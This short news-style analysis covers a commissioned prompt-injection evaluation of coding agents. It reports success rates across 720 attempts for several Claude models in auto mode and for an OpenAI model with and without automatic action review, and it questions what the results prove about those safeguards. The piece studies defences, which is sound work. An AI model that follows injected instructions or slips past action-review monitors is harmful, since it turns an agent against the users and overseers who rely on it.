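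Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents, using 72 injection scenarios tried ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Willison responded that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

The test is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. If this average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, leaving the detectors almost nothing to prevent. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, not against these models with their safeguards.

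The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about how much reviewing an agent's actions can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic review was on, a reduction of about two thirds. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test excluded safeguards built into either company's browser products. OpenAI has since updated its review system.
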